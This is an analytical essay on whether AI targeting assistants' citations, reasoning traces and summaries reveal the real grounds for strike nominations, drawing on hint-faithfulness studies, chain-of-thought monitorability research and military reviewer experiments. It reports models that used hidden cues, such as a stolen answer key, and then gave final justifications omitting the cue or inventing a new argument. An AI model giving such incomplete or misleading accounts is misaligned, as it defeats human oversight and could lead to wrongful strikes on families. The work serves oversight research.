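Removing whole documents from the invented prompt shows what each contributes to the nomination. Suppose the analyst measures how often the assistant nominates C with different documents missing:

| Documents in the prompt | Probability of nominating C | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.80 | |
| All but the intercepted call | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| All but the watch list | 0.35 | 0.45 |

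The justification cites the call, but removing the call barely changes the chance of nomination. Removing the watch list, which the justification doesn't mention, more than halves the chance of nomination. On the log-odds scale that ContextCite uses, the call adds 0.06 and the watch list adds 2.0.

If the software does not show probabilities, the analyst can estimate them by counting nominations over repeated runs, as in the name swap. Confirming a drop as small as 0.01 would take about 25,000 runs of each version, but the analyst only needs to know that the drop is small.

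Counting nominations may also be safer than reading a probability from a forced one-letter answer. In Rastogi's film example, supplying the missing date of death switched the model's written choice but raised the forced-answer probability only from 0.055 to 0.079. The irrelevant sentence raised it more, to 0.089, without switching the choice.

The calculation also shows that a citation can be faithful to its sentence without explaining why the assistant nominated the compound. The assistant needed the report of the call to write that a call took place, so it probably would not have written that sentence without the report. The citation studies test this link between a passage and a sentence, but a reviewer also needs to know whether the passage affected the choice among the six compounds.

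Deletion tests only the influence of what is in the prompt. If the assistant searched the archive for the owner's surname, the name may already have determined which reports came back. Removing those reports one by one would not reveal this, or the influence of an association the model learned in training.

### When two reports repeat one source

Deleting documents one at a time can miss a real influence. Suppose the informant's account led the model to nominate C, and a district summary in the same prompt repeated its claim. With both documents, the probability of nominating C is 0.80. Removing either one leaves it at 0.80, because the other still contains the claim, but removing both lowers it to 0.40. An analyst who tested them only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

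*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same problem with teams of AI agents. It found that when every agent had an identical copy, removing agents one at a time gave none of them credit, because the removed agent's copy still did the same work.

A fairer method is the Shapley value, which averages a document's effect over every possible order of adding the documents. Each of the two reports would then get 0.20, half of the 0.40 that they contribute together. But an exact calculation has to cover every combination of documents, which is 1,024 for 10 documents and more than a billion for 30. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that this is feasible only for small numbers of documents, and that passages retrieved for a single question tend to overlap.

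ContextCite works with two copies of a report but not with many. Random selection leaves out both copies about a quarter of the time, so the formula can detect their effect and assign about half of it to each. With five copies, any one of them matters only when the other four are left out, which happens in 1 selection in 16. Each copy would then get about a sixteenth of the effect, and the fitting procedure might reduce that to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may fail when many sources contain the same information.

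Published tests may understate the problem. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark that locates the evidence for an answer by hiding one part of a page at a time and filters out ambiguous cases. The benchmark had kept 68 per cent of the questions whose evidence appeared once, but only 37 per cent of those whose evidence appeared more than once.

Repetition may also sway the model. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites a finding that several paraphrases of one claim can change a model's answer more readily than the same number of different documents. One informant's story, repeated in three summaries, could therefore influence a nomination more than the accounts of three separate witnesses, and deleting the summaries one at a time would show no influence. The analyst should group reports that share an origin, as sourcing rules for human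 analysts already encourage, and delete each group together.

### What a correct but unfaithful citation is worth

A correctly cited report gives the reviewer evidence about the compound even if it played no part in the model's choice. The reviewer can read the drone note, ask who wrote it and when, and decide whether the three reports would justify a nomination by themselves.

But the cited reports do not show why the assistant preferred C to the other five compounds. The file on compound E may contain equally incriminating reports that the assistant had no reason to cite. The reviewer would have to request the same kinds of report on all six compounds to find out.

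Corrections may also not have the effect the reviewer expects. Suppose an analyst discovers that the intercepted call came from another house and removes it from the prompt. The assistant would still nominate C with a probability of 0.79, and it might well cite another report in place of the call. A reviewer who thought the nomination rested on its three cited grounds would expect it to weaken after losing one.

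Checking citations can also create false confidence. Khan and Bhuyan point out that a careful reader who opens the cited passage and finds the expected wording is reassured, even when the model did not use the passage.

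## Reasoning traces, summaries and final justifications

A reviewer who opens the three cited reports has checked only the assistant's final justification for nominating compound C. A reasoning model writes a trace before its justification, and the software may also summarize that trace. The trace, summary and justification can give different accounts of the same nomination.

Suppose the trace for compound C runs to 1,500 words. Early on, it notes that the owner's family name is on the watch list, and most of what follows is about C. It also notes that the intercepted call may have come from the house next door. The 80-word summary reports that the assistant compared six compounds and found the strongest recent reporting on C, but it omits both the name and the doubt about the call. The final justification lists the drone note, the call and the informant's account. Nothing in the summary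 or the justification is false, but only a reader of the trace could have questioned the name match.

### Who controls each text

The model generates the reasoning trace, and its developer decides whether anyone outside the company sees it. A different model, chosen by the developer, may write the summary, and the supplier of the targeting software decides whether to request and display it. The model that generated the trace also writes the final justification, but the supplier can shape its length, format and citations through the prompt. An armed force that buys the finished product may control only what its contract specifies.

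Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank reasoning traces, summaries and final justifications by their distance from the model's internal calculation. They argue that each step away can lose information or add distortions. A summary may leave out hedges and self-corrections, making the reasoning seem more coherent than it was, and the explanation on the reviewer's screen may be less faithful for the sake of clarity or persuasion. Their experiments cover only internal calculations and raw traces, so the argument about summaries is untested.

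### What developers show

Anthropic and OpenAI withhold raw traces from customers of their hosted models. The table draws on Anthropic's *Thinking* and OpenAI's developer guide, both as of late November 2026. The last row covers a model that anyone can download and comes from OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

| Model | Raw trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's other recent models | Encrypted copy that the customer cannot read | On request |
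| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models | Encrypted copy that the customer cannot read | By default |
| OpenAI's hosted reasoning models, up to GPT-6.2 Astra | Hidden; the customer may hold an encrypted copy | On request |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Readable, unless the customer excludes it | Not needed |

Anthropic used to show customers more of its models' reasoning. In October 2025, according to Anthropic's *extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, and customers who needed this from Claude 4 models could, in rare cases, ask the sales team. Anthropic now says that summaries prevent misuse. OpenAI describes its limits on reusing old reasoning as partly a safeguard against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's output. These terms apply to ordinary customers, and a defence ministry might negotiate better ones. The main press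 accounts of Claude's role in Maven do not mention whether reviewers see a trace, a summary or neither.

A supplier cannot easily get round the restrictions. Anthropic warns that its newest models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. When a customer sends encrypted reasoning back, both companies also check whether the earlier conversation has changed. If it has, Anthropic's newest models may reject the request, and OpenAI's models from GPT-6.2 onwards discard the reasoning. A customer cannot repeat Zaman and Srivastava's test on these models, because it involves removing a hint from the prompt but keeping the reasoning the model wrote when the hint was there.

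### What a summary can lose

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the model's reasoning, but the summarising model works only from the text, and that text may not show which idea mattered most. If the surname takes up one clause in 1,500 words, a competent summariser could reasonably leave it out, even though the surname decided the nomination.

No published test appears to measure how often summaries keep what a trace reveals. Researchers could run such a test on an open model by planting cues, collecting the traces that mention them and counting how many of the summaries mention them too. Only the developers can do this for hosted models, because outsiders never see the raw traces. Without such a test, a supplier has no basis for claiming that a summary would show the reviewer a cue that appears in the trace.

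A reviewer could also mistake a summary for the trace itself. In an example from OpenAI, the summary of how a model answered a question about the capital of France is in the first person and reads like a train of thought. Claude may write short progress updates for the person watching while it searches files or uses other tools. If the customer has asked for summaries, the software returns these updates in the same form as summarised reasoning, with nothing to distinguish them.

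A model can reason and still return a blank summary. According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, the o3 model sometimes returned no summary, particularly when it had access to tools. A targeting assistant that searches an archive also uses tools. In another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced empty summaries on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

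### From the trace to the final answer

The loss of information between trace and final answer is better documented, though only on civilian exam questions. In the hint tests on 12 open models, Young searched the traces and the answers separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". On average, about 87.5 per cent of a model's traces contained such a word, compared with 28.6 per cent of its final answers.

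The companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say* compares the two texts case by case. It covers 10,506 runs in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 3,402 | 5,820 |
| Trace omits the hint | 48 | 1,236 |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in 7,056 runs, or 67 per cent. The trace mentioned it in 5,820 of those, about four out of five. In the other 1,236, neither the trace nor the answer mentioned it. The answer almost never mentioned a hint that the trace had left out.

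The models differed widely in how often their answers mentioned the hint. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B did, although 93 per cent of its traces did. DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hint in 72.5 per cent of answers and Qwen3.5-27B in 79.9 per cent. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. When the prompt claimed that the model had chosen the answer before, the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer in 72.2 per cent of cases. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this figure was 38.7 per cent, and most answers mentioned the professor.

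These figures probably overstate the gap for a targeting assistant. The prompt told the models to select one answer, and many wrote only a letter, with no reasons. An assistant that has to justify each nomination would have more chance to mention the cue. The word search is also crude. Its list included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which a long trace may contain without referring to the cue, and it would miss a paraphrase in either text.

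The cases most like compound C are those in which the model did write a justification. One question was about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, and a hint, supposedly from a stolen answer key, gave the wrong answer, D. DeepSeek R1 wrote in its trace that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported B. In its final answer, it justified D on the grounds that these patients produce more dilute urine, leaving fewer minerals to build up on the catheter. That argument did not appear in the trace. Step-3.5-Flash wrote that D was correct "according to the given information", without mentioning that the information came from unauthorised access. The equivalent in a nomination would be writing "according to available reporting" when the source was a match with an old watch list.

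Young examined only about 60 transcripts this closely, which is enough to show that such rewriting happens but not how often. Young hypothesizes that training causes the gap, because developers who reward only the final answer do not train a model to keep the two texts consistent.

### Monitorability

Monitorability is a weaker property than completeness, because a monitorable trace only has to reveal what an overseer needs to know. For example, a trace that mentioned the watch list only in passing would still be useful to the reviewer of compound C.

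Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this makes traces worth monitoring. Their argument concerns automated monitors that look for signs that a model intends to misbehave, so applying it to a person who checks the grounds of a nomination extends it. METR's experiment, in which o3 identified nearly all the runs that had used a complex clue, is evidence of monitorability in the paper's sense.

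Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace may reveal what an overseer needs. First, some tasks need more consecutive steps than the model can carry out internally before it produces the next token, so it has to write intermediate results into the trace and read them back. Second, a model may write out its reasoning from habit, even on easier tasks that don't require it. Matching a surname to a list needs no written steps, so a model that mentions the surname in its trace does so out of habit, and that habit can change with the next version.

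Even on hard tasks, a trace may show the steps the model needed, which can look harmless, and omit other influences on its answer. In hint tests that Anthropic published in 2025, traces tended to mention hints less often on harder questions. This does not refute the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out the steps it needs, because a model given the answer no longer has to work it out, and Anthropic acknowledges that its questions did not require written reasoning.

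*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model score a trace for legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (roughly, whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Li and colleagues' measure requires a monitor to detect the behaviour in question more accurately than a simple baseline. In one of their tests, a monitor correctly sorted 22 cases by whether a professor's supposed opinion had changed the answer. A rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the result did not show that the trace had helped. A supplier who claims that its assistant's traces reveal bad nominations should likewise compare the monitor with one that sees only the nomination and its justification.

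### Why monitorability may fade

Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile because it depends on how developers currently train their models. When developers reward only correct answers, they don't grade how the trace looks, so it can contain things that a model would have learned to keep out of its answers. If developers start to reward traces for being short, tidy or inoffensive, the traces may become less faithful. Rewarding attractive final answers could have a similar but weaker effect, because the same parameters usually produce both the trace and the answer.

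An ungraded trace may drift away from readable language when a model is trained heavily on correct answers alone. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose traces mixed languages and were hard to read.

Models may also come to need less written reasoning. More capable models can do more of the work internally, and researchers are developing designs that reason in numbers without putting each step into words. Some current models already adjust how much reasoning they write. According to Anthropic, Claude may skip the trace when a request is simple, so an easy choice based on a name could leave no trace. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

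### Showing the trace or keeping it

Showing reviewers the raw trace would have exposed the surname behind compound C, but reading every trace would take far too long. In Young's study, the median length of a trace ranged from 827 tokens for one model to 3,818 for another. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need between two and a half and twelve minutes to read each one. Reading the traces for a thousand nominations, roughly the number of targets struck on the first day of the Iran war, would take between 43 and 200 hours. Real target files are also longer than exam questions. One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, which is enough time to read about 80 words.

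A raw trace also contains false leads. The assistant may mention the watch list, dismiss the match and nominate C on other evidence. A reviewer who then rejected the nomination because of the name would be wrong. A reviewer could also make the opposite mistake and treat the match as further evidence against the family.

Readers may also trust a trace because it is coherent. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jury had the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, but it rejected only 4 of the 34 analyses that human reviewers had judged incorrect. It unanimously accepted one detailed account of a memory error that could not have happened. People may do better, since two human judges with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, but they were not working at the pace of a targeting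 cell.

Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether users should see traces, but they add that visibility could backfire, because developers would be under pressure to make the traces look safe. In targeting, a supplier that trained its model on reviewers' rejections could teach it to write traces that reviewers find acceptable.

Keeping the trace for later takes no time from the reviewer and puts less pressure on the developer, though some pressure would remain because a trace can also embarrass a company in an inquiry. After a strike like the one at Minab, investigators could check a language model's stored trace for any mention of the site and see which records appeared in it. The trace would not prove what caused the nomination, and it would not protect the people in compound C, because investigators would open it only after the attack.

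Software could do part of the checking before approval. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* recommends flagging any difference between the contents of the trace and the answer. For compound C, a program could list the names and documents that appear in the trace but not in the justification, including the watch list. The list would also include everything the assistant had considered and set aside, so testers would have to check on invented nominations whether reviewers could use it. The best arrangement is probably to store every trace, run this comparison on every nomination, and let a reviewer or lawyer open the full trace when they cannot explain a difference.

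An armed force could do all of this with an open model on its own computers. With the hosted models from Anthropic or OpenAI, it could store only encrypted reasoning, and investigators would need the developer's help to read it. The contract would have to specify whether and how quickly the developer would help. If the developer refused, the force could still change the owner's name in the prompt and ask again, because that requires only the prompt and the answer.

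## How explanations affect military reviewers

The three reports cited for compound C can influence the reviewer even if they did not influence the assistant. A rationale works as a safeguard only if it helps reviewers refuse bad nominations they would otherwise have approved. Several recent experiments have tested how military personnel respond to a computer's advice, but none included a rationale written by a language model.

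### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. A person may follow wrong advice, or may miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The CENTCOM personnel who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence may have made the second mistake. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice in favour of human judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the system is more reliable.

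The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and accounts differ on whether the crew trusted the ship's combat system too much or too little. Wood listed overconfidence in the system among the causes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected its output.

An explanation that makes reviewers more willing to accept advice will reduce aversion, but it may also increase automation bias. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 nominations, of which 80 are sound and 20 are not, and explanations make the reviewer 20 percentage points more likely to approve nominations of either kind:

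| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sound nominations approved, out of 80 | 48 | 64 |
| Unsound nominations approved, out of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 60 | 72 |

The reviewer now makes more correct decisions, but only because most of the nominations were sound. The number of wrongly approved strikes has risen by half. An experiment therefore has to include wrong recommendations and report decisions on them separately to show whether explanations help reviewers catch errors.

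### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) reports two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting. According to the researchers' project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (2025), participants would assess intelligence about targets from either AI or human analysts in simulated scenarios. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer more to the AI.

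*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the paper's abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion to the system and encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of its recommendations.

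According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the second experiment added the explanatory material, and its scenarios showed three points of source data. The commenter also reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If this is right, a reviewer's approval depends partly on attitudes unrelated to the target or the explanation.

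Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account mentions a condition in which the added detail was false or had played no part in the system's output. The result therefore shows that detail makes personnel about as willing to act on a system's information as on an officer's, but not that they chose better targets. The justification for compound C also cites three pieces of source material and would probably reassure a reviewer in much the same way, although the surname decided the nomination.

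Even the rise in acceptance is relative to approval of strikes based on officers' information. If participants had approved 60 per cent of those strikes and 50 per cent of strikes based on the system's information, the gap could close because approval of the system's strikes rose to 60 per cent or because approval of the officers' strikes fell to 50. According to the abstract, explanations reduced aversion, which suggests that approval of the system's strikes rose, but a closed gap alone would not prove it.

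Shereshevsky also reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias. Because the study compared sources, this means only that participants did not favour the system over human officers. They could still have missed the system's mistakes, since someone who approved every strike from both sources would show no preference for either.

Shereshevsky's study is still good evidence against the common assumption that people reviewing AI recommendations will simply defer to them. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, claims that automation bias and short decision times "systematically transform nominal supervision into rubber-stamping". Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical scholars often make such claims without evidence and ignore the research on algorithm aversion. He calls his work a single study with clear limitations, and wants researchers to find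 out which conditions make people rely on AI more or less.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues varied whether the advice was correct. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, drawn from a 2022 survey of nine countries.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They told participants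 either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that its testing and training were still under way.

In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Kahn and colleagues counted 20 cases of automation bias, meaning that someone followed wrong advice, in 516 of these rounds among the cadets (3.9 per cent) and 143 in 1,592 among the public (9.0 per cent). These totals seem to include rounds in which the advice was right, so automation bias was impossible. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

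The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds (229 of 516) and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But cadets would have received AI advice in a total of about 516 easier rounds, and about half of that advice should have been right. In that case, 229 rejections would mean that they refused nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations.

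This is probably because the researchers defined following advice as switching to it. Cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most rounds they probably had the right answer before the advice arrived. When the advice agreed with a cadet's answer and the cadet kept it, the researchers seem to have counted that as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the system from a cadet's confidence in their first answer. The 44 per cent figure is therefore probably much too high, and the study is better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

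The study also does not establish why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. In their statistical model, knowledge of AI, trust in it and accuracy in the practice rounds did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT became popular in between.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers told them that the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and a cadet would normally be sensible to prefer a tested system. In this experiment, though, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, and the cadets could not check it. A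 supplier's description of its targeting assistant could influence reviewers in the same way.

The experiment included no explanations, but Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, according to which the best way to reduce automation bias is to make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. They add that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

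### Labels on a video screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, the Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that AI labels, whether correct or incorrect, made no measurable difference to officer cadets' decisions about whether to shoot. In the 2024 experiments, each of 81 cadets played a gunner protecting a patrol from a distance. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a stranger who came into view. Some strangers carried a rifle or other gun, and others a camera or phone. The cadets' orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

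Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated object-recognition software, and the researchers made some of the labels wrong. What the stranger was carrying affected how often cadets decided correctly in most versions of the experiment. Whether the labels were right, wrong or absent made no significant difference in any version.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes. They had also warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels entirely. The sample was also small. In the higher-resolution clips of one scenario, the stranger's gender had a significant effect, but a label effect of the same size would not have been significant because the label estimates were less precise.

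In both cadet studies, participants could check the advice by looking at the aircraft's tail or the object in the stranger's hand, at least in the easier cases. The reviewer of compound C sees only walls and a roof, and knows of the intercepted call only from the assistant. The cadets' resistance to bad advice is therefore encouraging for nominations that a reviewer can check by looking, such as a school with a visible playground, but it is much weaker evidence about nominations that rest on calls, informants and lists.

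### Explanations for right and wrong advice

Civilian researchers have varied both whether AI advice is correct and whether it comes with an explanation in the same experiment. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive and answering law-school admission test questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, as in the invented table above. The systems predate today's chatbots, and their explanations mostly highlighted or summarised reasons for a suggested answer.

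In a study for the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Danry and colleagues asked people to judge whether news headlines were true, with help from an AI that was sometimes deceptive. Language models wrote the AI's explanations. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones. Those deceptive explanations argued for false conclusions, whereas the justification for compound C contains no false statement, so its omission may be even harder to notice.

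Other findings are more favourable to explanations. DARPA's user studies found them most valuable when the AI was wrong. A 2023 monograph from the National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence officers, reports that experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when an AI agent gave more explainable recommendations. Self-rated experts were nevertheless reluctant to engage with the more sophisticated algorithms. Self-rated non-experts were significantly more likely to accept recommendations that the agent presented differently each time, and a follow-up survey suggested this was deliberate. The recommendations concerned user interface settings, a very different task from choosing a target.

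These results need not conflict. An explanation can give readers grounds to reject a recommendation by exposing a weak reason, but it can also lead them to accept a wrong answer by supplying good-sounding reasons for it. DARPA's results may not apply to a language model's rationale, because DARPA tested explanations that engineers had tied to each system's behaviour.

None of these experiments showed people a reasoning trace either, so it is unclear whether a trace's extra detail would help reviewers catch bad nominations or make them more willing to agree.

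### Quick approvals in war

Reports from Gaza suggest far more deference than the experiments found. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. Another told The Guardian that soldiers often trusted the system more than the judgment of colleagues grieving after the 7 October attacks, according to The Independent's *Israel reportedly used 'Lavender' AI system to ID thousands of dubious targets*. By contrast, the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* preferred human officers to the machine.

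Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues write that the reports of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If the reports are right, automation bias may be only part of the cause. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the reported checks of under a minute to a mixture of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and tired analysts.

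Time pressure alone does not seem to make people defer. The cadets at West Point had 10 seconds or less to identify each aircraft and still rejected most wrong advice, but they had to form their own view before they heard the recommendation. A reviewer who opens a finished nomination sees the system's answer and reasons first, and could not read much else in 20 seconds.

Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the senior officers who wrote the procedures. The army reportedly permitted personnel to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the raw intelligence, which would be such a procedure. An experiment that leaves each participant free to decide cannot measure the effect of such a procedure. Participants also know that researchers are studying them, as another of Schneier's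 readers noted, and their mistakes do not kill anyone.

Reviewers can also distrust a system and still approve many more strikes because of it. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If reviewers approved 80 per cent of the human analysts' targets, they would approve 80 a year. If distrust led them to approve only 40 per cent of the AI system's targets, they would still approve 7,300 a year. Each reviewer would also have far less time per target. This concern was behind critics' warnings at a Washington hearing in September, reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

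### An experiment on false rationales

Researchers could combine the methods of these studies to test whether reviewers notice an unfaithful rationale. Participants would be analysts, lawyers and commanders who review real nominations in their jobs, and they would work with a replica of their own system, as in *Black Box Warfare*. The researchers would invent the nominations, so they would know which were sound.

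The researchers would first run counterfactual tests on the language model to find nominations that depended on a bad cue, such as a shared surname, which the rationale left out. They would then prepare three versions of each file:

- The nomination and its evidence, with no rationale.
- The same file with the rationale the model wrote, which omits the cue.
- The same file and rationale, with one added sentence stating that the surname decided the choice.

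Each reviewer would see only one version of a given file, for either 20 seconds or ten minutes. Since the last two versions differ by a single sentence, any difference in approvals would show how much the missing reason affected reviewers' decisions. If reviewers rejected more of these nominations when the sentence was included, that would be evidence for advocates of explanation that a faithful rationale improves control. If they approved more with the model's own rationale than with none, that would be evidence for the critics that an unfaithful rationale does harm. If approvals barely changed, the force would do better to put its effort into testing the system and into access to the evidence.

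Most of the nominations in the experiment should be sound. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Reviewers who encounter an error in every second file will stay more alert than those who encounter one in fifty, so a test made up largely of bad nominations would make reviewers look better than they are.

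The experiment would not need to be very large. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 per cent in the approval of unsound nominations, researchers need about 390 decisions for each combination of version and time limit, or 2,340 for three versions and two time limits. If each reviewer saw ten unsound nominations among many sound ones, the experiment would need 234 reviewers, or perhaps twice that number to allow for the similarity between one person's decisions. *Black Box Warfare* recruited more than four times as many.

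## What a reviewer can infer from a doubtful explanation

A reviewer who knows that rationales can be unfaithful still has to decide how much weight to give the one in the file. The rationale may be evidence about compound C, about the assistant, or about both.

### Sound targets and faithful reasons

Call a nomination sound if the target really is a military objective. In the invented case, the nomination of compound C can be sound or unsound, and the rationale can be faithful or unfaithful:

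| | Compound C holds weapons | Compound C is a family home |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful rationale | It cites the three reports, and they determined the choice. | It gives the match with the watch list, and the match determined the choice. |
| Unfaithful rationale | It cites the three reports, but the surname determined the choice. | It cites the three reports, which are mistaken, and the surname determined the choice. |

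Only the rationale that mentions the watch-list match would alert the reviewer, who could then refuse to treat a shared surname as evidence. The reviewer reads the same text in the other three cases. Even a faithful rationale for targeting a family home might not alert the reviewer, because the assistant could have relied on the three mistaken reports and cited them.

A reviewer who discovers that the surname determined the choice has lost one reason to believe the nomination, though the compound may still hold weapons. If the assistant had compared the six files and preferred C because of its reports, it would have provided a second reading of the evidence, separate from the reviewer's own. Without that reading, the three reports have to justify the nomination by themselves, and the reviewer has to allow for the assistant having picked them.

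### What a clean rationale is worth

The reviewer usually does not know what determined the choice and can only estimate the chance that it was something improper. Suppose that 10 per cent of nominations rest on an improper cue, such as a shared surname, and that the model discloses the cue in 25 per cent of those cases, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed hints it had used in Anthropic's tests. Suppose also that the rationales for 5 per cent of the other nominations mention an improper cue that made no difference.

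Of 1,000 nominations, 100 rest on an improper cue, and 75 of those have a clean rationale. Another 855 clean rationales belong to the 900 nominations with proper grounds. The chance that a nomination with a clean rationale rests on an improper cue is therefore 75 / (75 + 855), or about 8.1 per cent. In general, it is:

q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + (1 − q)c)

Here q is the share of nominations that rest on an improper cue, d is the disclosure rate, and c is the share of the other nominations that have a clean rationale. The table keeps q at 10 per cent and c at 95 per cent:

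| Disclosure rate | Chance of an improper cue if the rationale is clean | Chance if the rationale mentions one |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.1% | 36% |
| 39% | 6.7% | 46% |
| 74.8% | 2.9% | 62% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |

If 10 per cent of nominations rest on an improper cue, and rationales mention such a cue in 25 per cent of those nominations and 5 per cent of the rest, then a mention raises the chance that a nomination rests on an improper cue from 10 to 36 per cent. A clean rationale lowers it only to 8.1 per cent, because clean rationales accompany 75 per cent of the nominations that rest on an improper cue and 95 per cent of the rest.

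The two middle rows are both for DeepSeek R1, one from the Anthropic experiment and the other from Young's. One figure would lead a reviewer to think an improper cue more than twice as likely as the other figure would.

A mention of a cue can also mislead, because the cue may not have changed the answer. A model that mentioned every cue it came across would get a perfect disclosure rate, so *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) also reports what share of R1's mentions came from answers it had switched. R1 mentioned one cue in 59.4 per cent of the answers it had switched, and 63 per cent of its mentions of that cue came from switched answers. Across the seven cues, R1's disclosure rate averaged about 25 per cent. The share of mentions that came from switched answers ranged from 11 to 85 per cent, excluding a cue that R1 hardly ever mentioned.

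An assistant's mention of an improper cue loses most of its value as evidence if the supplier has instructed the assistant to report anything suspicious. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* reports false alarms in 68.2 per cent of cases without an improper cue, though that rate may be inflated. If an assistant with that rate also disclosed 88 per cent of improper cues, a mention would raise the probability that one was present only from 10 to about 13 per cent.

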